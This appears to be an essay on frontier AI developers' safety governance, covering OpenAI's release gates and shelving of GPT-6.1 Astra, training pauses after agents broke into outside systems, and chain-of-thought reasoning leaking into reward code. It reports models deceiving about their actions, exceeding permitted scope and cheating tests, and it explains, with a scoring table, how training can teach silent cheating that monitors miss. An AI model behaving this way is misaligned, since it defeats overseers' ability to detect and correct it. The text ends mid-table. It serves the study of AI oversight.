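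The best evidence on this point comes from Anthropic's experiments with the blackmail test, in which training examples that also explained the model's values reduced misbehavior much more than examples of good behavior alone. The researchers compared kinds of training data, not kinds of specification, so a company could publish strict rules and still train on explanations. But the experiments do suggest that a lesson stored only as a list of correct responses will carry over poorly to new situations.

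The two companies' texts also differ less than the contrast suggests. Anthropic keeps some absolute rules. OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values in October 2026, partly to explain why the model should behave as it does, as Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reported. Mowshowitz still reads the result as a set of rules and thinks the gap with Anthropic has, if anything, widened. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a reader or a model what to do when the values conflict. An example taken from a real incident would at least have been hard enough for one model to get wrong.

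### What a changelog preserves

OpenAI writes that published rules constrain a company because it has to make every change explicit. This is true of the wording. OpenAI's repository archives every version released since February 12, 2025, though not the first draft, so readers can find a deletion from any archived version by comparing texts. The comparison can take work. In the October 2026 rewrite, OpenAI replaced "the assistant" with "GPT" throughout, so a simple comparison marks many sentences in which nothing else changed. Mowshowitz had a separate document made that marked the differences between the old and new texts.

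A summary can also hide a deletion by describing it as part of a broader category. OpenAI announced that it was retiring most of its detailed style guidance, saying that style should follow each user's language, culture and preferences. Mowshowitz found that "Love humanity" and "Be curious" had lost their own sections, which the summary did not mention. He objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style.

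He also noticed that the new list of risks combines misaligned goals and execution errors as failures originating with GPT. Earlier versions distinguished between the two, defining misaligned goals as cases where the model pursues the wrong thing and execution errors as cases where it pursues the right thing badly. Postmortem writers need that distinction because a model that deletes a customer's files by mistake calls for a different remedy from one that deletes them to hide something.

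Other weakenings were disclosed. OpenAI lowered the rule on controlling and disclosing side effects from the highest authority level to one that users can override, and listed this in the changelog. The change may have little practical effect, since users could already authorize many side effects. But OpenAI made it three months after the Hugging Face break-in, and the changelog entry that Mowshowitz quotes gives no reason.

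Some deletions are sensible. In August 2026 OpenAI removed guidance written for models that did not yet reason before answering. As it had explained in March, earlier models needed the advice to show their work before answering a hard calculation, while newer ones learn to do this in training. Staff could safely remove the advice because they knew why it had been added.

The public record rarely explains the purpose of clauses that came from incidents. The changelog for OpenAI's Model Spec shows what changed and when, but usually not which failure prompted a clause, who objected, or whether anyone changed the training data to match. OpenAI also says that when a model's behavior and the Spec disagree, it may correct either one. An editor can therefore fix a mismatch by deleting an inconvenient rule that models keep breaking, and needs to know what the rule was for to see what the company would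 lose. Cloudflare's engineering rules each link to a document that explains the reason for the rule. OpenAI could add a similar link beside each clause of the Spec, even one that only staff could open, with very little effort.

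## Launch reviews and release gates under competitive pressure

A rule in a model specification affects a launch only if someone is prepared to hold the launch back over it. OpenAI had a rule against flattery but still released the April 2025 GPT-4o update, because it trusted its metrics over its testers' doubts. A release gate is meant to settle such disputes in advance by specifying which findings stop a launch and who may override them.

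### Who reviews a model and who decides

OpenAI puts a new model through two reviews, one of which covers everyday behavior and usefulness. In May 2025, OpenAI explained that the tests that could block a launch in this review dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. It also checked how models answered questions about suicide and health. It had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch.

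The other review covers catastrophes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which updates a 2023 version, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three abilities that could cause such harm: biological and chemical work, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. For each, a model is "High" if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier and "Critical" if it opens a new one. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model and while it is still developing a Critical one.

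The decision then goes through these steps:

1. Staff test what the model could do for a skilled attacker, using a version that almost never refuses and the best available tools. They put the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from several departments, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper testing.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could happen, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains.
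4. The group recommends release, more evaluation or stronger safeguards.
5. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision.
6. A committee of the board can review the decision and demand reports, and the board itself can reverse it.

The advisory group has little independence. The company's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and picks its chair, and the framework states that the group cannot "filibuster", because leadership may decide without it. This arrangement makes someone accountable for the decision and keeps a committee with no stake in the product from delaying it indefinitely. But the person who judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable is also responsible for revenue, and only the board can overrule that judgment.

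In April 2025, neither of OpenAI's two reviews covered flattery, because it was far below the framework's definition of severe harm and involved no malicious user. OpenAI tried to close this gap in May by promising to let behavior problems block a launch.

### The promise after May 2025

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, OpenAI reported that the share of sycophantic replies to prompts designed to invite flattery had fallen from 14.5% for GPT-4o to under 6% for GPT-5. OpenAI had therefore built the test it promised, run it and disclosed the score, which was more than it had committed to in the postmortem. But the result is little evidence of whether a poor score would block a launch, because GPT-5 scored better than its predecessor and OpenAI did not say what score would have stopped the release.

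Within days, OpenAI faced a harder choice. It had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users protested that they missed its warmth. OpenAI quickly restored it for paying subscribers, although the model had just done more than twice as badly as its replacement on the company's own sycophancy test. This did not break OpenAI's promise, which concerned launches, and the company had some reason to relent, since people had built work and habits around the model and had been given no notice. Still, the decision resembled the one in April, because OpenAI knew about a behavior problem and sided with the users who liked the model anyway.

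OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. It said only about 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, so by then the company had little to lose by removing it. OpenAI also faced several lawsuits over conversations with the model.

Between those two dates the commercial pressure grew. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in The New York Times that in October 2025 Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told staff that the company was under the greatest competitive pressure it had ever faced and that the new, safer model was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A month earlier, OpenAI had written into its Model Spec that answers should not aim to increase revenue or unhelpful time on the site.

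A growth target affects the launch meeting even though it doesn't breach a safety promise. The growth team brings a number and a date, while the testers may again have only a feeling that something is off.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest public case of OpenAI stopping a launch over a model's behavior came on September 28, 2026, when the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. It had planned to release the model in ChatGPT and Codex in October, as the successor to GPT-6 Astra, the flagship it had released earlier in September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays The Wall Street Journal's report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks it had permission to do without checking back. *OpenAI scraps release of newest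 AI model over safety concerns* (News, 2026) reports that it sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

GPT-6.1 Astra improved on the measures customers care about, writing better and finishing more difficult tasks without help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task gets difficult. An agent that stops to ask at every obstacle is nearly useless, but one that never stops will eventually bypass a restriction that someone imposed on purpose. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that the model had largely overcome the laziness of earlier versions. This apparently made it less honest and more likely to exceed its scope.

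By holding the model back, OpenAI gave up some weeks of sales and a good week for publicity. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same day, and OpenAI's annual developer conference, where it usually presents new models, began the next. But OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training, so most of what it had spent was not wasted, and Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that other models would be released soon. The Associated Press story carried as NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) calls the decision a delay, which seems more accurate than "scraps".

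Deception was one of the four problems named in the May 2025 promise. Sixteen months later, OpenAI gave up a more capable model over it, despite pressure from a direct competitor. A lesson has to survive decisions that require this kind of sacrifice, and this is the best public evidence that the promise held.

Several doubts remain. Jain's published remarks don't mention the promise. GPT-6.1 Astra's faults were also the ones that had embarrassed OpenAI all summer, when its agents broke into other organizations' systems. Regulators, senators and state prosecutors were watching, so a launch might have been bad business as well as unsafe. Nobody outside the company knows what it would have done under less scrutiny. Customers also dislike faults like these once they find out about them. A fault that users enjoy, as they enjoyed GPT-4o's praise, would be a harder test, and OpenAI has not publicly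 faced one since GPT-4o.

OpenAI also never disclosed the model's score or the threshold it missed. Jain said only that it "didn't quite meet the bar". In December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* described the tests in its system cards for GPT-6.2, which check, among other things, whether a model bypasses explicit denials, conceals obstacles that kept it from finishing a task, or exceeds its permissions. These are very close to the reasons for shelving 6.1, so OpenAI may now run a regression evaluation for these problems on each generation. But without the earlier threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether 6.2 met the standard that 6.1 missed.

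### Less time to test

Developers under competitive pressure seldom remove a release gate outright, but they may weaken it by keeping the tests and allowing less time for them.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers just days to evaluate its newest models, compared with about six months for GPT-4. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework appeared shortly after these reports. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. The framework likewise says that tests have to keep up because models now improve more often, and that slower "deep dives" by experts check that the automated tests measure the right things.

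The reply is fair for known risks, because an automated test can ask an old question thousands of times overnight. It works less well for faults that nobody has thought of, which people find by exploring. One GPT-4 tester told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities came to light only two months into testing. Suppose testers come across a given hidden fault once every 60 days on average, at a constant rate. Their chance of finding it within t days is:

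1 − e^(−t/60)

That gives about 95% for six months and about 11% for one week. More testers or better tools would raise the one-week figure, but testing would have to be about 25 times as productive to match the six-month figure.

Adam Raine's parents make a similar claim about GPT-4o in a private lawsuit, alleging that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into one week to launch in May 2024, one day before a Google event. OpenAI denies responsibility for their son's death. The testing allegation has some support from outside the case. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that employees had described a one-week testing period. OpenAI said then that it had not cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

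### A threshold that depends on rivals

A developer can also keep the tests and lower what it requires of a model that fails them. The 2025 framework has a section on "marginal risk", the risk that one release adds to what is already in the world. It lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or Critical abilities and no comparable safeguards. As OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) summarizes the conditions, the company must first rigorously confirm that the situation has changed and judge that an adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

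Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause, among them Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. The conditions are stricter than the criticism might suggest. Two developers who both followed them could not keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other, because neither could go below the other's level. But OpenAI could easily remain more protective than a rival with no safeguards. The condition about overall risk would then be the only real limit, and OpenAI's own contribution to that risk would look smaller the more dangerous the rival's release was.

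Rivals also affect decisions less visibly. In every review, the framework has the advisory group consider the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The requirement to announce an adjustment does not clearly apply to this step.

### Exceptions

An exception sets a rule aside once without changing it. OpenAI made one when it launched the April 2025 update despite testers' doubts, and giving GPT-4o back to subscribers was nearly another. Good reasons for exceptions are easy to find, especially since test results can mislead in either direction. In a recent study, OpenAI found that models that often reason about how they are being evaluated respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Someone who wants to launch could cite this to explain away a bad score, but OpenAI also found that models that scored better on the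 test still tended to do better in real use.

The framework relies mostly on records to guard against exceptions. OpenAI says it will document the advisory group's decisions and reasons, and that employees may request a summary of test results and report suspected violations. The records help only if someone inside the company reads them, and the public cannot see them.

### Rewritten commitments

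The most thorough change is to the written commitment itself, and developers expect to make such changes. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists plans for updating the policy among the features that developers' documents share, along with a commitment to halt development if dangerous abilities emerge before the safeguards are ready.

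Since 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that commitment and replaced much of the old structure with published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

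The condition undermines the pledge where it was most needed. A company with a comfortable lead can easily wait a few months and has little temptation to skip the wait. In a close race, when the temptation is strongest, the new policy requires no pause. Anthropic can answer that an honest statement of what it will do is worth more than a promise it expects to break. Outsiders can also check roadmaps and reports more often than they could check a pause that might never come up.

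OpenAI's changes are smaller, and they loosen some commitments while tightening others. The 2025 framework dropped persuasion from its tracked categories and left it to the Model Spec and usage policies. Fortune described disinformation testing as having gone from mandatory to voluntary. The framework also shifted priority from safety drills to continuous attempts to break the safeguards. However, it required a Safeguards Report documenting how well each protection works.

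In the framework, OpenAI also said that it had no model at the Critical level and expected to update the document again before reaching it. In August 2026 OpenAI was still rewriting the document when internal evaluations suggested that GPT-6 Astra might have cyber abilities at that level. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that much of the document dated back to 2023. Under the existing text, OpenAI was to halt development in this case until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused its Astra work on August 7, confirmed on September 1 that the model was Critical, and began releasing it two days later with its full cyber abilities reserved for a small group of testers.

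That sequence is consistent with the framework if OpenAI specified and built the safeguards in the meantime. But a company that writes the standard while approval of its most valuable model is pending has an obvious interest in one the model can meet. Companies cannot as easily rewrite rules that others enforce. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, applies parts of the same approach to the company's duties under California and EU law, though the Preparedness Framework still governs practices that go beyond those duties.

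State prosecutors allege that OpenAI's culture put growth first. Florida sued in June 2026 and later asked a court to stop the company from deploying new models without outside safety checks. OpenAI responded that government frameworks have a necessary role in setting broad standards and that it remains committed to practical safety policy. California sued in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the attorney general's claim that 80 incidents showed a loss of control and that OpenAI "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". These are allegations by parties trying to win lawsuits, and the count of 80 means little until a court or an outside investigator has examined what the state counts as an incident.

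### Pauses before and after harm

In the second half of 2026 three large developers held back work that they could have continued:

| Decision | What prompted it | Harm beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses Astra work, Aug. 7 | Tests suggesting Critical cyber abilities | None known from Astra, but another OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face |
| OpenAI pauses deployment-focused training for two weeks and holds its largest planned run, Aug. | Hugging Face and a wider tightening of standards | Yes |
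| Anthropic pauses its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, Aug. | Its models had broken into three organizations during misconfigured tests | Yes |
| Meta delays a Muse model | Safety and security concerns, according to Mark Zuckerberg | None known |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, Sept. 28 | Deception and unauthorized actions in tests | None known from this model, but earlier OpenAI agents had caused similar incidents |

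These decisions delayed work and used computing power, which AI companies compete for. OpenAI's new monitoring takes about 20% extra computing power, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research and safety, as saying that staff could not proceed with their workloads until the new requirements were met. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the company also isolated those workloads from the network and designed its monitoring to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity.

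The developers' reasons for acting were less impressive than the costs. They acted before a model had done harm mostly when deciding whether to release it, and tightened the rules for training and testing only after their agents had broken into other people's systems. Meta's delay is hard to classify because Zuckerberg's account is the only public evidence of the reason for it.

The pattern follows from where developers put the release gates. A review just before launch comes early enough for a chatbot, which can do little harm before it has users, but an agent that writes code and reaches the internet can do harm during a test, months before that review. The 2025 framework partly anticipated this. For a model with High cyber abilities, it required safeguards against the model's own misbehavior, but only before large-scale use inside the company. It required stricter safeguards during development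 only for Critical models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an evaluation, which the release process was not designed to stop.

OpenAI has since proposed an earlier gate. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a written argument with evidence that a system's risks are acceptable, as used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that it can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behavior that is hard to predict.

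By November OpenAI had begun to use safety cases. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on a Chinese technology site, relays OpenAI's statement that safety cases slow releases but give the company more confidence in moving ahead. Under the older process, a reviewer who wanted to stop a model had to find something wrong with it, whereas a safety case requires the people who want to continue to show why it is safe. If they lack the time or evidence, the run waits. A hurried team can still write a weak case, so someone without a stake in the launch has to be able to reject it.

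### Whether stopping reduces risk

Anthropic defended its new policy by arguing that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe. It reasoned that if careful companies stop while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones lose the position that lets them do safety research and influence policy. OpenAI's clause on marginal risk relies on similar reasoning. Its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, also said in August 2026 that it was urgent to prepare for the same kind of development outside OpenAI.

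Whether the argument holds depends partly on how many users would move to a worse product. Suppose a careful company's agents cause one serious incident per million tasks, a careless rival's cause three, and the careful company handles ten million tasks a month. Withdrawing its agent prevents ten incidents a month. If all its customers go to the rival, they will suffer 30 there, so the withdrawal does harm. If a quarter of the tasks go to the rival and people do the rest themselves or wait, there will be 7.5. In this example, withdrawing helps whenever less than a third of the work moves.

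When a developer pauses to prevent an accident in training, hardly any work moves to competitors. If OpenAI had stopped its unsafe evaluation in July 2026, the company would not have lost customers to rivals, and Hugging Face would not have been attacked. The break-ins a developer causes are just as harmful when its competitors are reckless. Competition is therefore a much weaker argument against a short pause to fix a test environment than against staying out of the market for a year.

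Every developer can justify continuing by telling itself that it is more careful than the rest, and if they all do, nobody stops. A published commitment to stop under stated conditions helps, because regulators can see it and competitors can match it. The commitment loses most of that value if it applies only when the company has a lead, since two companies that are tied would both be excused.

The companies' strongest argument is that a developer that repeatedly waits while others launch will lose customers, staff and money, and eventually its influence over how the industry works. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, wrote that its September training pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. They called for safety standards that all developers share. Under such standards,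 all developers would share the burden, and a company could no longer cite its rivals as a reason to continue. The statement does not specify what finding should trigger a pause or who would enforce it.

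## Errors that returned after they had been reported

OpenAI wants developers to justify each large training run in writing before they continue it. The justification would have to show, among other things, that the code that computes rewards receives only what the developer intends. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI admitted that some of their reward code had been receiving more than they intended. Anthropic had already reported a smaller case in February. In 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, failed publicly in February, May and July, and xAI gave similar explanations for the first two failures.

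### Why developers keep reasoning away from the reward

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers or acts, which people and automated monitors can read. Models sometimes write openly in it that they are about to cheat. OpenAI has relied more on monitoring chains of thought since the Hugging Face break-in.

In reinforcement learning, each scored attempt at a task is called an episode. Suppose a model has to repair a program and gets 1 point if the program passes its tests. An honest repair succeeds 40% of the time, while code written to fool the tests always passes. Now suppose the grader also reads the reasoning and takes off half a point when the model says it is going to cheat. The average scores are:

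| What the model does | Grader sees only the program | Grader also reads the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Tries honestly | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cheats and says so in its reasoning | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cheats without saying so | 1 | 1 |

In the middle column, the model gains nothing by hiding its plan, but in the last column silent cheating scores best, so training favors it. A larger penalty would make open cheating score worse than honesty, but silent cheating would still score best. The model would cheat as much as before, and the monitor would detect none of it.

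In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Mowshowitz, blogging as thezvi, quotes OpenAI researchers' conclusion that training a model not to think about cheating may help in the short run, but does not remove all misbehavior and can lead the model to hide its intent. The researchers advised developers not to put strong training pressure on the reasoning of their most advanced models.

An engineer can easily apply such pressure by accident, by passing the whole transcript to the reward code without first removing the reasoning. A language model grader instructed to reward good conduct may well mark down a stated plan to misbehave, even though nobody asked it to judge the reasoning.

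### Anthropic's four disclosures

The first case concerned Claude Opus 4, whose reasoning was exposed to graders. This seems to have happened because Anthropic had unclear priorities about whether to avoid it, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Redwood, an AI safety research group, credits METR and Anthropic with clearing up the matter. METR was the outside reviewer of Anthropic's (2025) pilot risk report on Opus 4, which was finalized that October.

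In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had tried to avoid directly influencing the model's reasoning during reinforcement learning, as it had with the Claude 4.5 models. A technical error nevertheless let the reasoning affect the reward in under 0.01% of episodes. In all of these episodes, a simulated user asked for a long report on a subject open to misuse. The episodes were concentrated late in training, when less training remained that might dilute the effect.

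Two months later, Anthropic reported a much larger case in its risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, a considerably more capable model. Reward code had been able to see the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a second leak in Opus 4.6 had gone unnoticed when Anthropic reported the tiny one.

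Before training, Anthropic reviews its environments (the simulated tasks and the code that scores them) for loopholes and for rewards that don't match the instructions. It has found and fixed numerous faults this way. The review could also have checked whether the reward code can read the model's reasoning, but the checks Anthropic describes do not include this.

The fourth disclosure is in Anthropic's Risk Report of August 14, 2026, which covers events up to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Mowshowitz, again as thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes its estimates of how many training episodes had leaked reasoning into the reward:

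| Model | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

Mowshowitz treats these figures as lower bounds. The figure for Opus 4.6 is at least 20 times what Anthropic reported in February. The figure for Mythos Preview is lower than April's 8%, perhaps because Anthropic counted differently or examined the episodes more closely. Anthropic also admitted that it had found more leaks after believing almost all of them were gone.

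Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the most troubling entries, because Anthropic released them in June, about two months after it had described the problem in detail. The figure shows that the warning came too late, or led to too little action, to protect these models. It doesn't prove that new leaks appeared after the warning, because part of their training may have taken place before April.

### What the leaks did to the models

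In April, Anthropic was unsure whether the error had significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, though it thought some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets was plausible. By August, according to thezvi, it had concluded that the leak had made the model's reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring. The evidence came from SHADE-Arena, a test in which an agent has to complete an ordinary task and a secret harmful one without another model noticing. Anthropic saw no sign that the reasoning had become less faithful in general.

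Claude models were already getting better at this test before Mythos Preview. With extended reasoning, Opus 4.5 mentioned the secret task in its reasoning in 74% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 26%. In February, Anthropic suggested an explanation other than the leak. Early in Opus 4.6's training, Anthropic had taught it from the written reasoning of earlier Claude models, mainly Opus 4.5, and Opus 4.6 sometimes also reasoned in its answers, which graders do score.

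Ryan, one of Redwood's authors, likewise guesses that the accidents are not the main reason why Claude models reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's do. He attributes the difference to ordinary training on the answers, because a model that doesn't sharply separate reasoning from answering may carry habits from one to the other. If he is right, Anthropic could prevent every such accident and still lose much of the value of reading the reasoning.

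When new models are trained on old models' reasoning, the damage from an error can also outlast the error. Developers have to reapply a safety fix to each generation, but a habit of leaving things unsaid can pass to the next model with no further action, because the training examples already contain it.

The August report also describes an error that Anthropic caught early. To train the model to admit misbehavior, engineers had prepared examples in which it appears to have misbehaved and then owns up. A bug caused the training to reinforce the misbehavior as well as the admission. The resulting early version of the model was about twice as likely as Mythos Preview at a similar stage to continue harmful behavior that someone had started for it. Fixing the bug largely corrected the behavior, but Anthropic still restarted training from an earlier point for the model that became Fable 5 and Mythos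 5. The restart took extra time and computing power, which suggests that Anthropic is willing to spend both to undo a training error when it finds one early. However, it found some of the reasoning leaks only after it had released the models.

An older fault, the confusion over the invented chicken company, also seems to have persisted, despite Anthropic's plan to filter such transcripts out of its training data. The Opus 4.6 system card has a section on "continued hallucinations" about the scenario, and the August report lists repeated training on such transcripts among the process failures. Unless all of that training predates the filter, the filter missed some transcripts.

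### Redwood's criticism of Anthropic

After the April disclosure, Redwood Research argued that Anthropic should have changed its process when the small error in Opus 4.6 occurred, at least enough to rule out this particular fault. It guessed, in what it called wild speculation, that many groups were building training environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking them all.

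If so, removing leaks one at a time would hardly help. Suppose each new environment has a 1-in-500 chance of exposing the reasoning and a developer builds 1,000 new environments for each generation. The chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. Removing last year's leaks does not change that chance for next year's environments.

Redwood thought the problem should have been easy to find by reading 100 randomly chosen inputs to the reward code, which would take a few hours. If 8% of episodes contain the reasoning, the chance of missing it in 100 samples is about 0.02%. But the August estimate for Opus 4.6 was 0.2%. At that rate, 100 samples would have caught the leak only about 18% of the time, and a 95% chance of catching it would have required around 1,500 samples. Redwood's estimate now looks too optimistic for Opus 4.6, but it holds for Mythos Preview.

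Its other proposal, which does not depend on how common the leak is, is a program that takes an episode, changes only the reasoning, and checks whether the reward changes. Engineers can run it on every environment before training starts, including those that supply few episodes. Redwood estimated that a reasonably reliable process would take a couple of person-weeks to build. In software engineering's ranking of fixes, the program is an automated test. A shared program that removes the reasoning before any reward code receives the transcript would be even more durable.

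The leak may have been harmless in many episodes, because code that checks whether a spreadsheet is correct does not use the model's reasoning. But Anthropic says that in some cases preference models, which score answers much as a person would, also received the reasoning, and it could easily have affected their scores.

Redwood also pointed out that Anthropic's case for the safety of its current models does not rely much on reading their reasoning. It assumed that Anthropic takes more care over what the case does rely on, and it thanked the company for disclosing the errors. Redwood worries about later models, for which a mistaken safety assessment could be catastrophic, and about companies that hand more of their engineering to AI systems that may not notice such mistakes.

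Anthropic does not seem to have replied to Redwood publicly. The closest it has come is a target in its August report, described in an item on the trading platform Webull, that new controls should bring the share of leaking episodes below 0.1%. This target is looser than the 0.01% that Anthropic thought it had achieved in February, and probably more realistic. Readers can hold the company to it, unlike most of the promises in its postmortems, if Anthropic keeps publishing the share for each model.

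### OpenAI's disclosure

In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of training pressure. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made the same mistake. Some graders had been able to read the reasoning during the reinforcement learning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. By OpenAI's count, this affected under 3.8% of samples for the most affected model, and GPT-5.5 was not affected.

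OpenAI found the problem by building a system that detects this kind of training automatically and running it on past training runs. It had sent a draft of its account to Redwood, which responded with Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The review describes three kinds of evidence that the damage was small:

- OpenAI compared graders that could read the reasoning with graders that could not. Any difference in their scores was too small to measure easily.
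- A score for how well a monitor can detect misbehavior from the reasoning stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant, and the score did not change. It did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.
- In separate experiments, OpenAI let graders see the reasoning, in all but one case for more samples than in any released model. This did not noticeably change the properties of the reasoning that it measured.

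The reviewer wrote that this removed about 80% of his concern about the news. To explain the rest, he gave a hypothetical example in which GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the episodes that the affected grader scored, and the grader penalized the model only for those. The grader scored 1.5% of all episodes, so the penalty would apply to about 15 episodes in a million. (The review gives ten times as many, apparently by mistake.) OpenAI's tests probably would not detect such a rare penalty, but in a very large training run it might still teach the model not to mention the subject.

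He put the chance that training had suppressed statements of this kind at about 3%. The size of the training run matters most for this question, and OpenAI keeps it secret for commercial reasons. He also noted that the evidence would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of choosing which facts to report.

OpenAI responded to the criticism by editing its post to answer the most important questions in the first version of the review. This was a better result than any of the developers' earlier postmortems had produced, because a critic who knew enough to find the gaps saw the text in time for the company to fill them.

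### Grok's system prompt

Grok's failures in 2025 happened in public, so they required no disclosure. On May 14, the Grok account that answers questions on X, Musk's social network, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes one such reply to a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics. xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt that directed it to give a particular response on a political topic.

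xAI promised three changes, Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, since whoever made the unauthorized change had got around the existing process. It would also set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems missed. According to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing “white genocide” into conversations*, xAI never said who had made the change or how.

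In February, Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and xAI said an employee had changed the live prompt without permission. It gave almost the same explanation three months later, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) noted. Although xAI had identified the problem in February, an employee could still change the prompt without permission.

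On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI gave a different cause this time. An update to code that fed into the bot had added old instructions to its prompt, including to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering and not to fear offending people. Users' extremist posts then influenced its replies. xAI removed the faulty code, which it said had been live for 16 hours.

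None of the measures promised in May was well suited to the fault in July. Reviewing prompt edits does not catch instructions added by other code, and publishing a prompt file reveals them only if the file contains everything the model receives. The promised round-the-clock monitoring team should have helped whatever the cause, but the faulty code was live for 16 hours in July, while the May episode lasted a few hours. The team was either not yet working or slow to act.

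Like Cloudflare's staged rollout, the promised review covered one route for changes but not another. xAI could have covered both Grok failures by assembling the complete prompt exactly as the model would receive it, testing it on a few hundred ordinary and provocative posts, and releasing the change to a small share of users first. The test would have caught Grok answering a baseball question by talking about South Africa.

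Grok has produced offensive answers since then. In November 2025, for example, it claimed in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were used for disinfection. Without a published cause, nobody outside xAI can tell whether the July fault had returned, the model's training was flawed, or a user had provoked the answer.

### When a repeat counts as a recurrence

Two incidents can look alike by coincidence, and two with the same origin can look quite different. To call the second a recurrence, one needs to know that it had substantially the same cause, that the same control was missing, and that the company had diagnosed the earlier incident in time to act on it. The cases here meet these conditions to different degrees:

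| Later incident | Earlier incident | Same cause | Same missing control | Diagnosed in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small leak in Opus 4.6 | Opus 4 | No, an error instead of an unclear policy | Probably | Probably |
| Large leak in Mythos Preview | Small leak in Opus 4.6 | In kind, though the specific errors differ | Yes | Doubtful, since the larger error was already there |
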